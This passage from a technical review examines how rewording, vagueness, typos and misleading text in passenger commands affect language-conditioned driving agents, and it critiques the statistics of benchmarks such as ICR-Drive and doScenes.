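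AMIE's commands average 9.4 words, or slightly fewer if the total includes punctuation. Talk2Car's typed commands average 11, and LangAuto's distance-based right turns have at most eight, so real commands are longer than a benchmark's, but not enormously. Only about 4.5 words of the average AMIE command carry a label. Okur and colleagues don't report how many commands ran to 20 or 30 words, and commands that long may be the hardest for an agent.

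A **qualifier** narrows an instruction by direction, distance, place, time, manner or condition. Passengers often give a direction and a place. The single recorded passenger never gave a distance, and AMIE has no separate label for one. People also say when something should happen and how fast to go. AMIE contains 246 words for time and 114 requests to go faster or slower. Nobody seems to have counted finer requests about manner, such as "take this corner gently".

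Some typed commands include a condition. One worker in the study by Deruyttere and colleagues wrote, "After that man in the blue top has passed, turn left". The car has to find the man, track him and wait until he has passed before turning. There is no count of how often passengers speak like this.

**Landmarks.** People often describe a stopping place by something they can see. *Towards Understanding End-of-trip Instructions in a Taxi Ride Scenario* (2018) gives examples such as "Stop right next to the white car" and "behind the big tree should work", which people wrote for synthetic images and photographs of streets. To carry out such a request, a driver has to identify the object, work out the position relative to it, and recognise the action. The dataset records the intended position as a distance and an angle from the object, so a program can check whether a position is "behind" it.

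Finding the object a command refers to isn't easy, because the average Talk2Car image contains 4.27 objects of the same category. "Park behind the car" would often fit several cars, so people add colours, positions or landmarks to narrow it down. One command is to park behind a silver car and next to a lamppost with an orange sign.

The meaning of pointing words such as "here", "there" and "that one" depends on the speaker's position, and often on a gesture or a glance. Passengers in AMIE sometimes gestured when they explained where to pull over or park. A transcript that includes the words "over there" doesn't show where the passenger was pointing.

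Parchami, Saberpour and colleagues (2026), in *Speak to the City*, measured how much head direction can help identify the building a person is asking about. Forty-six people sat in a parked car and watched drives through Stuttgart and Sindelfingen, Germany, on virtual-reality headsets. They asked 2,256 usable questions about buildings they passed, and later identified the building they had meant. A model that used head direction and the positions of the buildings, but not the words, picked the right building in 76.3% of cases. Adding the words raised this to 83.3%.

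These results suggest that a text-only agent lacks much of what it needs to understand "that one", although the questions were about buildings rather than driving commands, and the model had trained on other questions from the same people. People tend to look at a thing before they mention it, so Parchami and colleagues included the five seconds before each question. The car in their videos mostly drove at 20 to 45 km/h. At 45 km/h, a car covers about 62 metres in five seconds, so it may already be beside the entrance by the time a passenger has finished saying "in there".

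The word "right" can also be ambiguous. "Turn right here" can mean "turn to the right at this point" or "turn at exactly this point". Stress and context usually make the meaning clear in speech, but a transcript has only the three words.

Some requests are indirect. "I'm late" could be a request to drive faster or take another route, or it could just be a complaint. Talk2Car has typed examples of this style, including one in which the worker points out "my son on the stairs" before asking the car to pick him up. AMIE's labels record what a passenger wanted but not how directly the passenger asked for it.

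**Hesitation and self-correction.** AMIE's transcripts contain fillers and interrupted words, but Okur and colleagues count them together with "please" and punctuation. *DRIVE* (2025) lists five types of disfluency: repetitions, false starts, pauses, corrections and filler words. Its examples include "We're meeting at 5—oh, no, 6" and a driver who breaks off a sentence to ask for a different route. These examples come from a prompt that has a language model play a driver, so they show what researchers expect to hear and aren't evidence of how often drivers speak this way.

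When people correct themselves, the wrong word stays in the command, so an agent that picks out keywords from "right, no, left" finds both directions.

*Grounding Linguistic Commands to Navigable Regions* (2021) reports that many of the Talk2Car commands used for validation contain more than one action. One command is to "turn right instead of left" and then move into the lane behind a truck once the truck has pulled forward. The paper also uses simpler commands, newly written for 500 images, to test its system under controlled conditions. This is a reasonable way to isolate a problem, but it removes variation that real passengers' commands would have.

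Requests can also overlap. *DriVLMe* (2024) uses more than 8,000 utterances from conversations in the CARLA simulator. Participants believed they were talking to a self-driving car, but a hidden person controlled it while another created unexpected situations. Participants sometimes described the next task before the car had finished the current one, and sometimes spoke at the same time as the person posing as the car. A benchmark that gives one instruction at a time doesn't test either behavior.

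**Speech-recognition errors.** Google's general-purpose speech recogniser had a word error rate of 13.6% on the AMIE recordings. This is the number of words replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number spoken. At that rate, a command of average length contains more than one error, although about half of the errors may fall on unlabelled words. The rate was almost the same for pairs of passengers (13.7%) as for single passengers (13.5%).

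The errors had little effect on Okur and colleagues' own language models. On the rides with two passengers, the score for labelling details fell from 0.96 with human transcripts to 0.93 with the recogniser's output, where 1 is perfect. But these models had also trained on the recogniser's output and could adapt to its mistakes. A driving agent trained only on clean sentences would not have that advantage. Newer recognisers probably make fewer errors than the one from 2019, but speech is still hard to recognise in a noisy car with two people talking.

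A bilingual passenger might switch languages partway through a command, or pronounce a street name in the local way within an English sentence. Bilingual people do this in other conversations, but none of these studies reports how often it happens in commands to a car.

The evidence for each kind of variation is therefore uneven:

| Variation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Words with no labelled content | Counted: 52% of the words in AMIE's commands |
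| Missing road names and distances | Counted, but for one passenger |
| Pointing words | Counted, with very different results in two studies |
| Fixed objects as landmarks | Counted for one passenger; many typed examples |
| Speech-recognition errors | Counted: 13.6% in AMIE, with a 2019 recogniser |
| Hesitation | Present in AMIE, but without a separate count |
| Several requests at once | Common in typed commands; no count from passengers |
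| Conditions and indirect requests | Typed examples only |
| Correcting a slip of the tongue | Invented examples only |
| Switching languages | Plausible, with no examples from a car |

### One left turn in ten wordings

Suppose a car is 200 metres from a junction with traffic lights and a petrol station on the corner, and the passenger wants to turn left there. The first wording below is a canonical instruction with a direction, a distance and a place. The other nine are invented, but they use the kinds of variation described above.

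| Wording | Words | Direction | Distance | Place | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "In 200 metres, turn left at the lights." | 8 | Kept | Kept | Kept | – |
| 2. "Turn left." | 2 | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | – |
| 3. "Left at the lights, please." | 5 | Kept | Dropped | Kept | Politeness |
| 4. "Turn here." | 2 | Dropped | Dropped | Only "here" | – |
| 5. "Take the turning by the petrol station." | 7 | Dropped | Dropped | Kept, with another landmark | – |
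| 6. "Could you go left up here, just past that white van?" | 11 | Kept | Dropped | "Here" and a van that may move | Politeness |
| 7. "Go right, no, sorry, left at the lights." | 8 | Kept, after a mistake | Dropped | Kept | Correction |
| 8. "Okay, so, um, you'll want to be going left in a bit, at those lights." | 15 | Kept | Dropped | Kept | Hesitation, vague time |
| 9. "Once the bus has gone, left at the lights, and then stop by the chemist." | 15 | Kept | Dropped | Kept | Condition, second request |
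| 10. "My sister's place is down that road there." | 8 | Dropped | Dropped | Only by pointing | Indirect request |

Verbosity, the number of words used for the same request, is a poor measure of how much information an instruction contains. Wordings 1, 7 and 10 all have eight words, but one is complete, one includes a direction that the passenger has taken back, and one contains no request for a turn. Wording 8 is three times as long as wording 3 but adds only a vague "in a bit" to the direction and place. An experiment that compares short and long instructions should therefore hold the qualifiers fixed, or it will mix up the effect of length with the effect of information.

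A command can still be clear when the passenger drops a qualifier. "Turn here" is enough where the only turn is to the left, and "turn left" is enough if the passenger means the next left. Wordings 4, 6 and 10 also depend on when the passenger speaks, and 6 and 10 may depend on where the passenger is looking or pointing. A benchmark that stores only the sentence can't test whether an agent would understand these commands in a car.

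## How much does driving change when only the wording changes?

The most direct way to test how wording affects an agent's driving is to run the same simulated drive twice and change only the instruction. Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026) ran this kind of counterfactual test on LMDrive and BEVDriver in *ICR-Drive*, short for "instruction counterfactual robustness". An agent is robust if its driving does not get worse when the instruction changes.

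On short routes, rewording an instruction or adding typos lowered LMDrive's driving score by about a fifth. On long routes, some of the same changes seemed to improve its driving. It is odd that typos would help, so some of these differences in score may be due to chance.

### How ICR-Drive rewrites the instructions

The test uses routes from Shao and colleagues' LangAuto benchmark. Each agent drives every route first with the original instructions, as a baseline, and then with rewritten ones. The weather, traffic and seed (the number that starts the simulator's random number generator) stay the same. Hamid and colleagues changed neither agent.

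Rule-based templates produce the rewrites, with eight variants in each of four families. The examples here are invented and start from "In 50 metres, turn left at the lights":

| Family | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The phrasing but not the meaning | "Take a left at the lights, 50 metres ahead." |
| Ambiguity | A direction, time or distance disappears | "Turn at the lights." |
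| Noise | Typos, punctuation and capital letters | "in 50 metres trun left at teh lights" |
| Misleading | The text claims authority and conflicts with the route | An official-sounding order to go somewhere else |

Hamid and colleagues call the first three families "goal-preserving", but that is debatable for the ambiguity family, because "Turn at the lights" no longer specifies which way to turn.

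Templates let anyone reproduce exactly the same rewrites, but the results may depend on quirks of the rules. Hamid and colleagues therefore repeated the test with rewrites by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. In the prompt, they defined the family and told the model to change only the text of the instructions.

For each family f, the effect on the driving score is a simple difference:

ΔD(f) = D(f) − D(original)

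Here D(f) is the mean driving score over all routes with that family's wording, and D(original) is the mean with the benchmark's own wording. A negative result means the agent did worse with the rewrites. With GPT-4o's paraphrases, for example, LMDrive scored 53.04 on the short routes instead of 70.40, so ΔD is −17.36. The same subtraction works for route completion and the infraction score.

Hamid and colleagues used LangAuto's shortest and longest groups of routes. A route in the shortest group averages 5.1 navigation instructions and one in the longest about 20, according to Shao and colleagues. If an agent carried out each instruction correctly 95% of the time, it would complete five in a row 77% of the time but twenty only 36% of the time. One might therefore expect rewording to hurt driving more on the long routes.

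### Large losses on short routes and mixed results on long ones

With the template rewrites, LMDrive's driving score on the short routes fell from 70.40 to about 55 or 56 under each of the three goal-preserving families. Under misleading text it fell to 36.76. BEVDriver's score barely moved under noise on these routes, though misleading text hurt it badly too. The table lists changes in the driving score, including those for GPT-4o's rewrites:

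| Routes and agent | Rewrites | Paraphrase | Ambiguity | Noise | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, LMDrive | Templates | about −15 | about −15 | about −15 | −33.64 |
| Short, LMDrive | GPT-4o | −17.36 | −33.77 | −15.19 | −27.41 |
| Short, BEVDriver | GPT-4o | −8.89 | −9.62 | −1.96 | −12.78 |
| Long, LMDrive | Templates | +5.11 | −7.10 | +9.44 | −4.40 |
| Long, LMDrive | GPT-4o | +7.98 | −6.12 | −5.04 | −7.87 |
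| Long, BEVDriver | Templates | −5.59 | −17.65 | −6.12 | −14.25 |
| Long, BEVDriver | GPT-4o | −7.65 | −14.57 | −2.72 | −20.05 |

A person would hardly notice most of the changes in the noise family, yet they hurt LMDrive's driving as much as a paraphrase did. A misspelling changes the tokens the language model receives, and LMDrive probably saw few misspellings in training because ChatGPT wrote its training sentences.

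On the long routes, LMDrive did better with paraphrases from either source and with typos in the templates. With typos, its score rose by 9.44 points and its route completion by 15.50. Discussing a similar gain with GPT-4o's paraphrases, Hamid and colleagues note that LMDrive's baseline on these routes is only 35.63 because it fails many of them anyway, and suggest that a rewording may occasionally push it towards a better path at a junction. They don't count this as robustness, and they're right not to, because an agent that drives better when its instructions contain typos is responding to something other than their meaning.

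The low baseline also limits how far LMDrive's score can fall. Misleading text lowered it by 34 points on the short routes but only 4 on the long ones. If a car has already left its route at the third instruction, the wording of the remaining seventeen can't make any difference.

BEVDriver behaved more consistently. It lost points on the long routes in every family of rewrites, whoever wrote them, and ambiguous and misleading text always lowered its score more than paraphrases or typos did.

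### Wrong turns, stalled cars and clean records

Hamid and colleagues also looked at how the failed drives on the long routes ended. Some ended because the car strayed too far from the route, usually after a wrong turn, and others because it got stuck or ran out of time. Ambiguous instructions mostly led to wrong turns, and misleading ones did so even more. Noise led to more stalls. Paraphrases often had a subtler effect. In the paper's illustrated example, the car makes the correct turn but starts it at a different moment and takes a different curve.

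A passenger can easily tell that a stalled car has failed, but a car that smoothly takes the wrong exit shows no sign of having misunderstood. Hamid and colleagues call the second kind of failure a "silent failure" and consider it the biggest danger in deployment.

Some wrong turns in these tests have causes other than rewording, since an agent can leave the route even when the instruction is clear. Winter and colleagues report that their agent, BEVDriver, struggles with instructions like "In x meters, turn left" and turns at the next opportunity instead.

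If a car obeys misleading text that orders it to leave its route, the benchmark counts this as a failure because the order has no real authority. A deployed car would need to resist such text. But an agent that ignored language altogether would also be unaffected by it, so a large drop under misleading text is also some evidence that the agent uses its instructions. LMDrive's training on misleading instructions doesn't cover this case, because the road layout ruled those instructions out, whereas an order to take a different road can be feasible.

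Hamid and colleagues give two interpretations of this result that don't fit together well. In the main paper, they describe cars that follow the misleading instruction and leave the route. In the supplement, they note that LMDrive's infraction score rose slightly, from 0.935 to 0.941, under GPT-4o's misleading text on the short routes. They conclude that the agent avoided the conflicting manoeuvres but could no longer finish the route. That conclusion doesn't follow from the infraction score, because a car can take the wrong road without hitting anything or running a light.

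A higher infraction score can even be a sign of failure. With GPT-4o's ambiguous instructions, BEVDriver's infraction score on the long routes rose from 0.820 to 0.985, close to perfect, but its route completion fell from 59.70 to 35.13. The car committed fewer violations because it drove a shorter distance before leaving the route. The higher infraction score partly offset the lower completion, so the driving score fell by only 30% while completion fell by 41%.

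### Route completion and the worst case

Hamid and colleagues recommend route completion and the largest drop in the driving score across the families as the main measures for tests of wording. Route completion is the measure most directly affected when an agent misses a turn, and it doesn't improve when the agent gives up early.

The case for the worst-case measure is stronger than the paper makes it. The family that did the most damage changed with the source of the rewrites, but the size of the largest drop changed little:

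| Agent and routes | Largest drop, templates | Largest drop, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| LMDrive, short | 33.64 (misleading) | 33.77 (ambiguity) |
| LMDrive, long | 7.10 (ambiguity) | 7.87 (misleading) |
| BEVDriver, long | 17.65 (ambiguity) | 20.05 (misleading) |

This may partly be luck, as there are only three comparisons. It also weakens Hamid and colleagues' claim that ambiguity causes the largest falls in route completion for both agents and both sets of routes. In their GPT-4o results, BEVDriver lost 30.14 points of route completion on the long routes with misleading text and 24.57 with ambiguous text.

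Picking the worst of several results overstates the drop, because chance alone will make one of them look bad. If single runs vary by 2 to 4 points and wording has no effect, the worst of four families will still be about 2 to 4 points below the baseline on average. That difference is small compared with a 34-point drop, but not compared with a 7-point drop.

Completion isn't a safe measure on its own either. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) tested driving agents on a road that two parked cars narrowed or closed. When the gap was too narrow to pass safely, SimLingo never stopped and hit the cars in all 12 runs. Its mean driving score of 52.2 was still the highest of any agent, while those that stopped correctly every time averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. Progress raised SimLingo's score more than collisions lowered it. A wording test that measured only completion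 would reward the same behavior.

### How much of the difference could be chance?

CARLA can give different results from the same inputs, so ICR-Drive is not justified in attributing changes in score to language alone just because everything else stays the same. Bulat and colleagues ran one scenario five times with the same seed, including two runs from the same command, and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics engine diverged.

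Earlier work found the same problem. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) identifies collisions and the load on the computer as key sources of variation in CARLA. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), pedestrians move at random even when the seed is the same.

Averaging over many routes reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. When Shao and colleagues ran the best version of LMDrive three times, its average driving score had a spread of 3.6 points on the short routes and 2.3 on the long ones. If these spreads are standard deviations, two single runs would typically differ by √2 times as much, or about 5 points on the short routes and 3 on the long ones. These figures are only a rough guide, because the spreads for the five pretrained versions of LMDrive ranged from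 1.5 to 7.2 points, depending on the language model and route length.

By that measure, LMDrive's loss of about 15 points on the short routes is hard to attribute to luck, but the changes of +5.11 and −4.40 on the long routes could well be luck. The gain of 9.44 under noise is almost three times the typical difference, which on its own would make chance an unlikely explanation. But with GPT-4o's typos, LMDrive loses 5.04 points. The gap between the two results is 14.48 points, about as large as the losses on the short routes. Either the effect of a typo depends heavily on which letters change, or the runs varied more than Shao and colleagues' figures suggest. Neither explanation would justify concluding that typos help LMDrive or that it tolerates them.

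Repeated runs would help decide between these explanations. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025) describes the usual LangAuto protocol as running each experiment three times and averaging the results. Hamid and colleagues report averages over routes but no spread over repeated runs. A fifth family that repeated the original sentences unchanged would have shown how much the score varies when the wording stays the same.

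All four differences for an agent on a set of routes share one baseline, so a baseline that is high by chance makes every family look harmful. LMDrive's baseline of 70.40 on the short routes is about 4 points above the 66.5 that Shao and colleagues published. Measured from 66.5, the losses under the goal-preserving families shrink to about 11 points, which is still substantial. The shared baseline may partly explain why three very different families show nearly identical drops.

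For BEVDriver, the baseline may not come from the same experiment as the results compared with it. Winter and colleagues published driving scores of 70.2 and 48.9 and completion rates of 81.3 and 59.7 for the short and long routes. ICR-Drive lists the same four numbers to two decimal places, each ending in zero. Four new measurements would be very unlikely to match that closely. Hamid and colleagues don't say whether they ran the baseline again, but their infraction score of 0.874 has one more digit than the published 0.87.

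If BEVDriver reused the published scores, its "matched" comparisons are between new runs and three-run averages from another laboratory. Such comparisons can be very misleading. When Winter and colleagues retrained a version of LMDrive and tested it with their own frame rate and controller settings, it scored 14.2 on the long routes, compared with a published score of 31.3.

Differences of 6 to 9 points between wordings are no larger than the shifts in BEVDriver's score caused by changes that have little to do with phrasing. An earlier training checkpoint scored 77.5 on the short routes and 39.6 on the long ones. Five more epochs (passes through the training data) lowered the short-route score by 7 points and raised the long-route score by 9. Removing LangAuto's built-in misleading instructions, which should have made the task easier, lowered the short-route score from 70.2 to 60.6. Giving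 navigation instructions more often brought it back up to 66.8, which suggests that the frequency of instructions matters as well as their content.

A paraphrase can also change the score without the agent misunderstanding anything, and more runs wouldn't remove this problem. If the new wording makes the car start its turn half a second later, the car meets different traffic and may have to wait for a pedestrian it would not otherwise have met. To distinguish this from a misunderstanding, a test has to check whether the car made the requested manoeuvre. In a benchmark by You and colleagues that does check this, success was also fragile across paraphrases.

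LMDrive's loss on the short routes is therefore ICR-Drive's most reliable result for that model, because it appears with paraphrases and typos from both sources and exceeds the known variation. BEVDriver's large losses on the long routes with ambiguous and misleading text also appear with both sources, but their size is unreliable because the baseline is uncertain. The smaller differences don't justify ranking the families.

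### A newer agent and reworded warnings

A later experiment suggests that rewording does little harm as long as the new wording keeps the information. In *LANTERN*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a version of SimLingo to use warnings about hazards that its camera can't see yet, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. Each warning follows a fixed template that describes the event and gives the hazard's position in metres.

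Liu and colleagues use a score from 0 to 100. It is zero if the car collides, commits a serious violation, gets stuck, or brakes without reason on a matching route with no hazard. Otherwise it combines progress, safety margins, early reaction and quick recovery. The trained agent scored 34.6 without warnings and 75.5 with them. When they reworded the warnings, the score fell to 57.7 and the share of drives with a collision rose from zero to 25.7%.

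That average combines three kinds of rewording, each tested on about 40 different routes. The table compares each with the original warnings on the same routes:

| Reworded warning | Score, reworded | Score, original | Collisions, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words, same event and position | 83.1 | 77.9 | 0% |
| Less direct description of the event | 51.1 | 69.2 | 28.2% |
| Generic warning without a position | 37.5 | 69.3 | 50.0% |

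Light rewording did not hurt the agent's driving, although the agent had trained on fixed templates. The apparent gain of 5.2 points is probably due to chance, so the other rows may be off by roughly as much. LMDrive, by contrast, lost 15 points or more on short routes when instructions were paraphrased. Removing information hurt performance in both experiments.

The position given in these warnings may account for much of their effect, and the lightly reworded warnings still include it. It doesn't have to be exact, because shifting it by two metres left the score at 75.5, although 3.4% of the drives then ended in a collision. The generic warnings lack both the position and the details of the event, so it's unclear from the results which loss mattered more.

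Light rewording may also be safe only for familiar hazards. Liu and colleagues tested three hazards that were absent from training, on one route each. With a cyclist, the agent braked 1.95 seconds before the hazard began when given the original warning and 1.80 seconds before when given a paraphrase. With an ambulance, the original warning prevented a collision and the paraphrase didn't. With a parked car that reversed into the lane, only the original warning made the agent brake early. Three routes are too few to estimate how often a paraphrase fails where the original wording works.

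A hazard warning is an easier test of language than a navigation instruction in one respect. The right response is nearly always to slow down or yield, so the agent doesn't have to work out which road the words refer to.

### Two related agents and no test of length

ICR-Drive covers two closely related agents, LMDrive and BEVDriver. BEVDriver builds on LMDrive's design, and Winter and colleagues trained it on Shao and colleagues' driving data and instructions. If those instructions contain too little variety, both agents will have the same weakness, and similar results from them are weaker evidence than similar results from two independently developed systems.

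Both agents also use language models with about seven billion parameters that were already old by 2026. A newer model might handle typos and unusual phrasing better, but it wouldn't necessarily drive better. When Winter and colleagues replaced BEVDriver's original Llama model with the newer, instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, the driving score on the long routes fell from 48.9 to 33.2. They hadn't optimized the training for the new model, and they didn't test rewording, so it is still largely unknown how well newer agents handle reworded navigation instructions.

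Hamid and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested in one simulator, and their templates don't cover slang, switches between languages or conversations with several turns. They scored whole routes, so they can't tell from the scores which words caused a failure. GPT-4o rewrote every instruction on a route, so the measured drop in performance is closer to what a passenger who phrases everything unusually would cause than to what one odd sentence would cause.

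None of ICR-Drive's four families controls instruction length either, although Hamid and colleagues name verbosity as one way real instructions vary. A paraphrase may happen to be a few words longer or shorter. Ambiguous instructions tend to be shorter, but they also contain less information, so they can't isolate the effect of length. ICR-Drive therefore doesn't measure how an agent responds to a passenger who gives the direction, distance and place correctly but takes thirty words to do it.

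## What happens when an instruction is longer, vaguer or wrong?

Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues came closest to testing instruction length, using real recordings instead of a simulator. They gave OpenEMMA, an open-source driving model, the doScenes annotations, in which people wrote what they would have told a taxi driver. Longer instructions were associated with smaller errors, but the scenes with long instructions were also easier to predict without any instruction. When an instruction is vague or wrong, it isn't obvious what the agent should do.

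### Five bands of length on real recordings

OpenEMMA gives a vision-language model front-camera images and the car's recent motion. The model describes the scene, lists the road users that matter and works out what the car should do next. It then predicts ten steps of speed and curvature, which together give a path. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues changed only the prompt, adding the passenger's instruction and telling the model to give it priority unless it was unsafe.

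They ran 849 scenes with and without instructions and measured the average displacement error. After they removed the scenes with the largest errors, the results by length were:

| Words in the instruction | Error without it (m) | Error with it (m) | Change (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 3.001 | 3.323 | +0.322 |
| 5–8 | 3.002 | 3.076 | +0.074 |
| 9–12 | 2.916 | 2.887 | −0.029 |
| 13–18 | 2.925 | 2.902 | −0.023 |
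| 19 or more | 2.795 | 2.784 | −0.011 |

The shortest instructions raised the error by 11%, and instructions of nine words or more lowered it by 1% at most. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues conclude that short instructions make predictions worse and that very long ones may be too wordy to help much. The second conclusion is weak because the gains for 9–12 words and for 19 or more differ by less than two centimetres, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

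Even the first conclusion partly reflects differences between scenes. In the second column, where the model never received the instruction, the error still falls from 3.001 to 2.795 metres as the instructions get longer, apparently because people wrote more about scenes that were easier to predict. That difference between scenes accounts for 0.206 of the 0.539-metre gap in error between the shortest and longest bands in the third column.

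Longer instructions also tend to be more detailed. Instructions that mentioned no object in the scene raised the error from 3.014 to 3.397 metres. Those that mentioned only fixed objects lowered it slightly, from 3.054 to 3.027, and those that mentioned only moving objects lowered it from 2.830 to 2.764. A four-word instruction has little room to describe an object, so the shortest band and the group without objects probably contain many of the same instructions. The annotators had also watched the whole clip, so a longer instruction can reveal more of the path the model has to predict.

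Timing may explain why even a short, correct instruction can be worse than none. If the model starts turning when it is told to "turn left", but the recorded driver turned three seconds later, the error grows. *doPlan* (2026), a dataset of multi-stage passenger instructions, stresses that a request for a future manoeuvre may call for little or no immediate change in the path. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up treats every instruction as something to act on, but they didn't check whether early turns caused the errors.

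Individual scenes also suggest that an instruction's content matters more than its length. In one, OpenEMMA predicted a left turn into oncoming traffic until it received the seven-word instruction "Go straight when the stoplight turns green".

Neither ICR-Drive nor this study varied the number of words while keeping the request the same, so it is still unknown how much rambling alone harms an agent's driving.

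### Where the 98.7% improvement comes from

The paper's headline result is that instructions reduced the mean error by 98.7%. Many scenes have instructions from several annotators, so Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues also report the error with the best and the worst phrasing for each scene:

| Mean error (m) | No instruction | Best phrasing | Average phrasing | Worst phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
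| All scenes | 6,201 | 10.0 | 78.5 | 151.4 |
| Without the worst 2.5% | 2.879 | 2.732 | 2.929 | 3.11 |

Roughly twenty of the 849 scenes account for more than 99.9% of the total error, so the mean of six kilometres over a few seconds of driving doesn't describe a typical scene. The total is about 5.3 million metres, and the scenes that pass the filter contribute only about 2,400 metres of it. The other twenty or so have an average error of some 250 kilometres each. In these scenes the model had placed waypoints far outside the recorded surroundings, often when the car should have stayed still for a long time.

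Instructions made these absurd outputs rarer or smaller, which would be useful if the effect held up. But the evidence comes from about twenty scenes, and the study didn't test an irrelevant sentence in place of the instruction, so any extra text about waiting might have had the same effect.

Without the outliers, the average instruction made the prediction 1.7% worse. The paper also reports a 5.1% improvement, but that figure compares the baseline with the best phrasing for each scene, which Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues could identify only after computing the errors. The model's output also varies from run to run, so the better of two runs would tend to beat a single baseline run even if all three used the same words. The 0.38-metre gap between the best and worst phrasing therefore reflects both the wording and this random variation.

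### Several requests in one instruction

LangAuto-Sequential, the track in which software merges some consecutive instructions, indirectly tests how agents handle longer instructions in closed loop. Shao and colleagues found that merging lowered LMDrive's driving score from 36.2 to 34.0, and from 34.0 to 31.9 when the agent used a different language model. Route completion fell in both cases while the infraction score hardly changed, so the agents seem to have got lost more often rather than driven less carefully.

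Each drop is about as large as the variation between runs, which was 2.3 points for the first agent and 3.8 for the second. But the software merged only about 10% of the instructions, or roughly two on a route with twenty, so if the drops are real, each merged instruction hurt performance considerably. Length may not be the cause, because the agent also has to keep track of which part of a merged instruction it has finished.

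You et al. tested instructions whose steps depend on each other, such as visiting two parking spaces in order or using a particular space if the first is occupied. Six agents made 504 attempts at these tasks and completed none. They also rarely completed simple requests, so this result doesn't show how much harder the extra steps made the tasks.

People also add requests while the car is carrying out an earlier one. In *Conditional Driving from Natural Language Instructions* (2019), a user gave a simulated car a two-part instruction and then interrupted it three times at random moments. The car finished its current manoeuvre before starting the next command. That is sensible in the middle of a junction, but it would be the wrong response to "no, stop". The experiment is a single demonstration, so it can't show how often the approach works.

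### When is a vague instruction ambiguous?

Whether a missing qualifier makes an instruction ambiguous depends on the scene as well as the words, and a short definition makes this precise. Let L(S) be the set of manoeuvres that are legal in scene S. For an instruction u, let

F(u, S) = the manoeuvres in L(S) that fit u

If F contains one manoeuvre, the instruction has only one possible meaning in that scene. If F contains several, the instruction is ambiguous in that scene. If F is empty, the car can't carry out the instruction as given.

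Martinez-Sanchez and Greer recorded the legal options each time their car came to one of 117 junctions, for a total of 321 encounters. Their counts show how often the missing direction in "make a turn up ahead" would matter:

| Legal options | Encounters | What "make a turn up ahead" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 67 | Left or right |
| Right or straight | 58 | Nothing: turn right |
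| Left or straight | 51 | Nothing: turn left |
| Left, right or straight | 145 | Left or right |

The instruction is ambiguous at 212 encounters (67 + 145) and clear at the other 109. An instruction that includes a direction is never ambiguous in this sense, but it can be impossible to follow. "Turn left" matches no legal option at 58 of the encounters.

These proportions come from one city and only from junctions with at least two options, so they aren't rates for roads in general. They also depend on reading "up ahead" as this junction and not the one after it. A missing distance can also make an instruction ambiguous, as when "turn left" could mean either of two side streets 30 metres apart.

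Context can also remove options. If the car knows the destination, or the passenger mentioned the station a minute ago, "make a turn" may have only one sensible reading even where both turns are legal. S should therefore include all the information the agent has, not just the road. LangAuto's agents have very little context, because the benchmark gives them instructions but no destination or route points.

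The definition doesn't help with slips of the tongue. Suppose a passenger wants to turn right but says "left". The car can detect the mistake from the road only if there is no legal left turn, which was the case in 58 of the 270 encounters where a right turn was legal, or about one in five. In the rest, "left" is a clear and legal instruction, even though it isn't what the passenger wants.

### Guessing against a hidden route

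In one of the "ambiguity" rewrites by Hamid and colleagues, an instruction to go ahead and turn left becomes "Make a turn up ahead." The benchmark still scores the car against the original route, which the agent can't see. Where left and right turns are both legal, even an agent that understands the sentence perfectly has to guess which one to take.

Suppose an agent faces the 321 encounters, always turns as asked, and picks a side at random when two are open. If the hidden route is always one of those two, the agent would be right at all 109 settled encounters and at half of the other 212, for an expected 215 out of 321, or 67%. It would get through five such junctions in a row 13% of the time. This isn't an estimate of ICR-Drive's results, because CARLA's junctions have a different mix of options and not every LangAuto instruction concerns a turn, but it shows that missing information alone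 can produce a large drop.

The way Hamid and colleagues generate these rewrites makes the problem worse. For paraphrases and typos, their program identifies the manoeuvre in the original instruction, picks a template for it, and checks that the rewrite still describes it. The program draws the vague rewrites from one list for all manoeuvres and doesn't check them, because they no longer contain the words the check looks for. In one of the paper's illustrations, an instruction that begins with "Continue" replaces "Next T-junction, turn right." The new instruction is less specific and may also send the car somewhere else.

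A fall in the driving score under this family therefore combines brittleness, where the agent fails although the scene makes the meaning clear, with guessing, where no agent could know the meaning. More varied training sentences might fix the brittleness, but the agent would still have to guess when the passenger gives no direction.

An agent that picks a direction without asking has still failed in use, even if its guess was reasonable. A passenger who ends up on the wrong road won't care that the instruction was incomplete, and a human driver would probably have asked "left or right?" *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, found the same behavior. When a request got no follow-up, the most common failure was that the agent ignored the ambiguity and wrote code for the most likely meaning.

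ICR-Drive is right to count these runs as failures, but they don't show that the agent misunderstood. LMDrive can't ask for clarification, so its driving score can't distinguish an agent that would have asked from one that never noticed the gap in the instruction.

### Wrong commands at junctions in 2021

A discrete command can also be wrong. In *Evaluating Robustness over High Level Driving Instruction for Autonomous Driving*, Carton, Filliat and colleagues (2021) gave five agents incorrect commands at junctions in CARLA. Ten junctions had no left exit, ten had no right exit and ten had no exit straight ahead. At each junction, the agent received either a command to take the missing exit or "follow lane", the command for a road without junctions.

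That made 60 short runs per agent. Carton and colleagues reasoned that a human driver would either stop before the junction or take one of the available roads. They counted a run as unsafe if the car hit something, left the road or stopped in the middle of the junction. They also tested each agent on CARLA's older navigation benchmark, where the commands are always correct:

| Agent | Success with correct commands | Unsafe runs with wrong commands |
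|---|---|---|
| Learning by Cheating (imitation learning) | 98–100% | 23 of 60 |
| MaRLn (reinforcement learning) | 98–100% | 13 of 60 |
| Own agent, given a perfect labelled image | 100% | 35 of 60 |
| Own agent, camera image | 40–98% | 16 of 60 |
| Own agent, camera image, also trained to label it | 68–92% | 3 of 60 |

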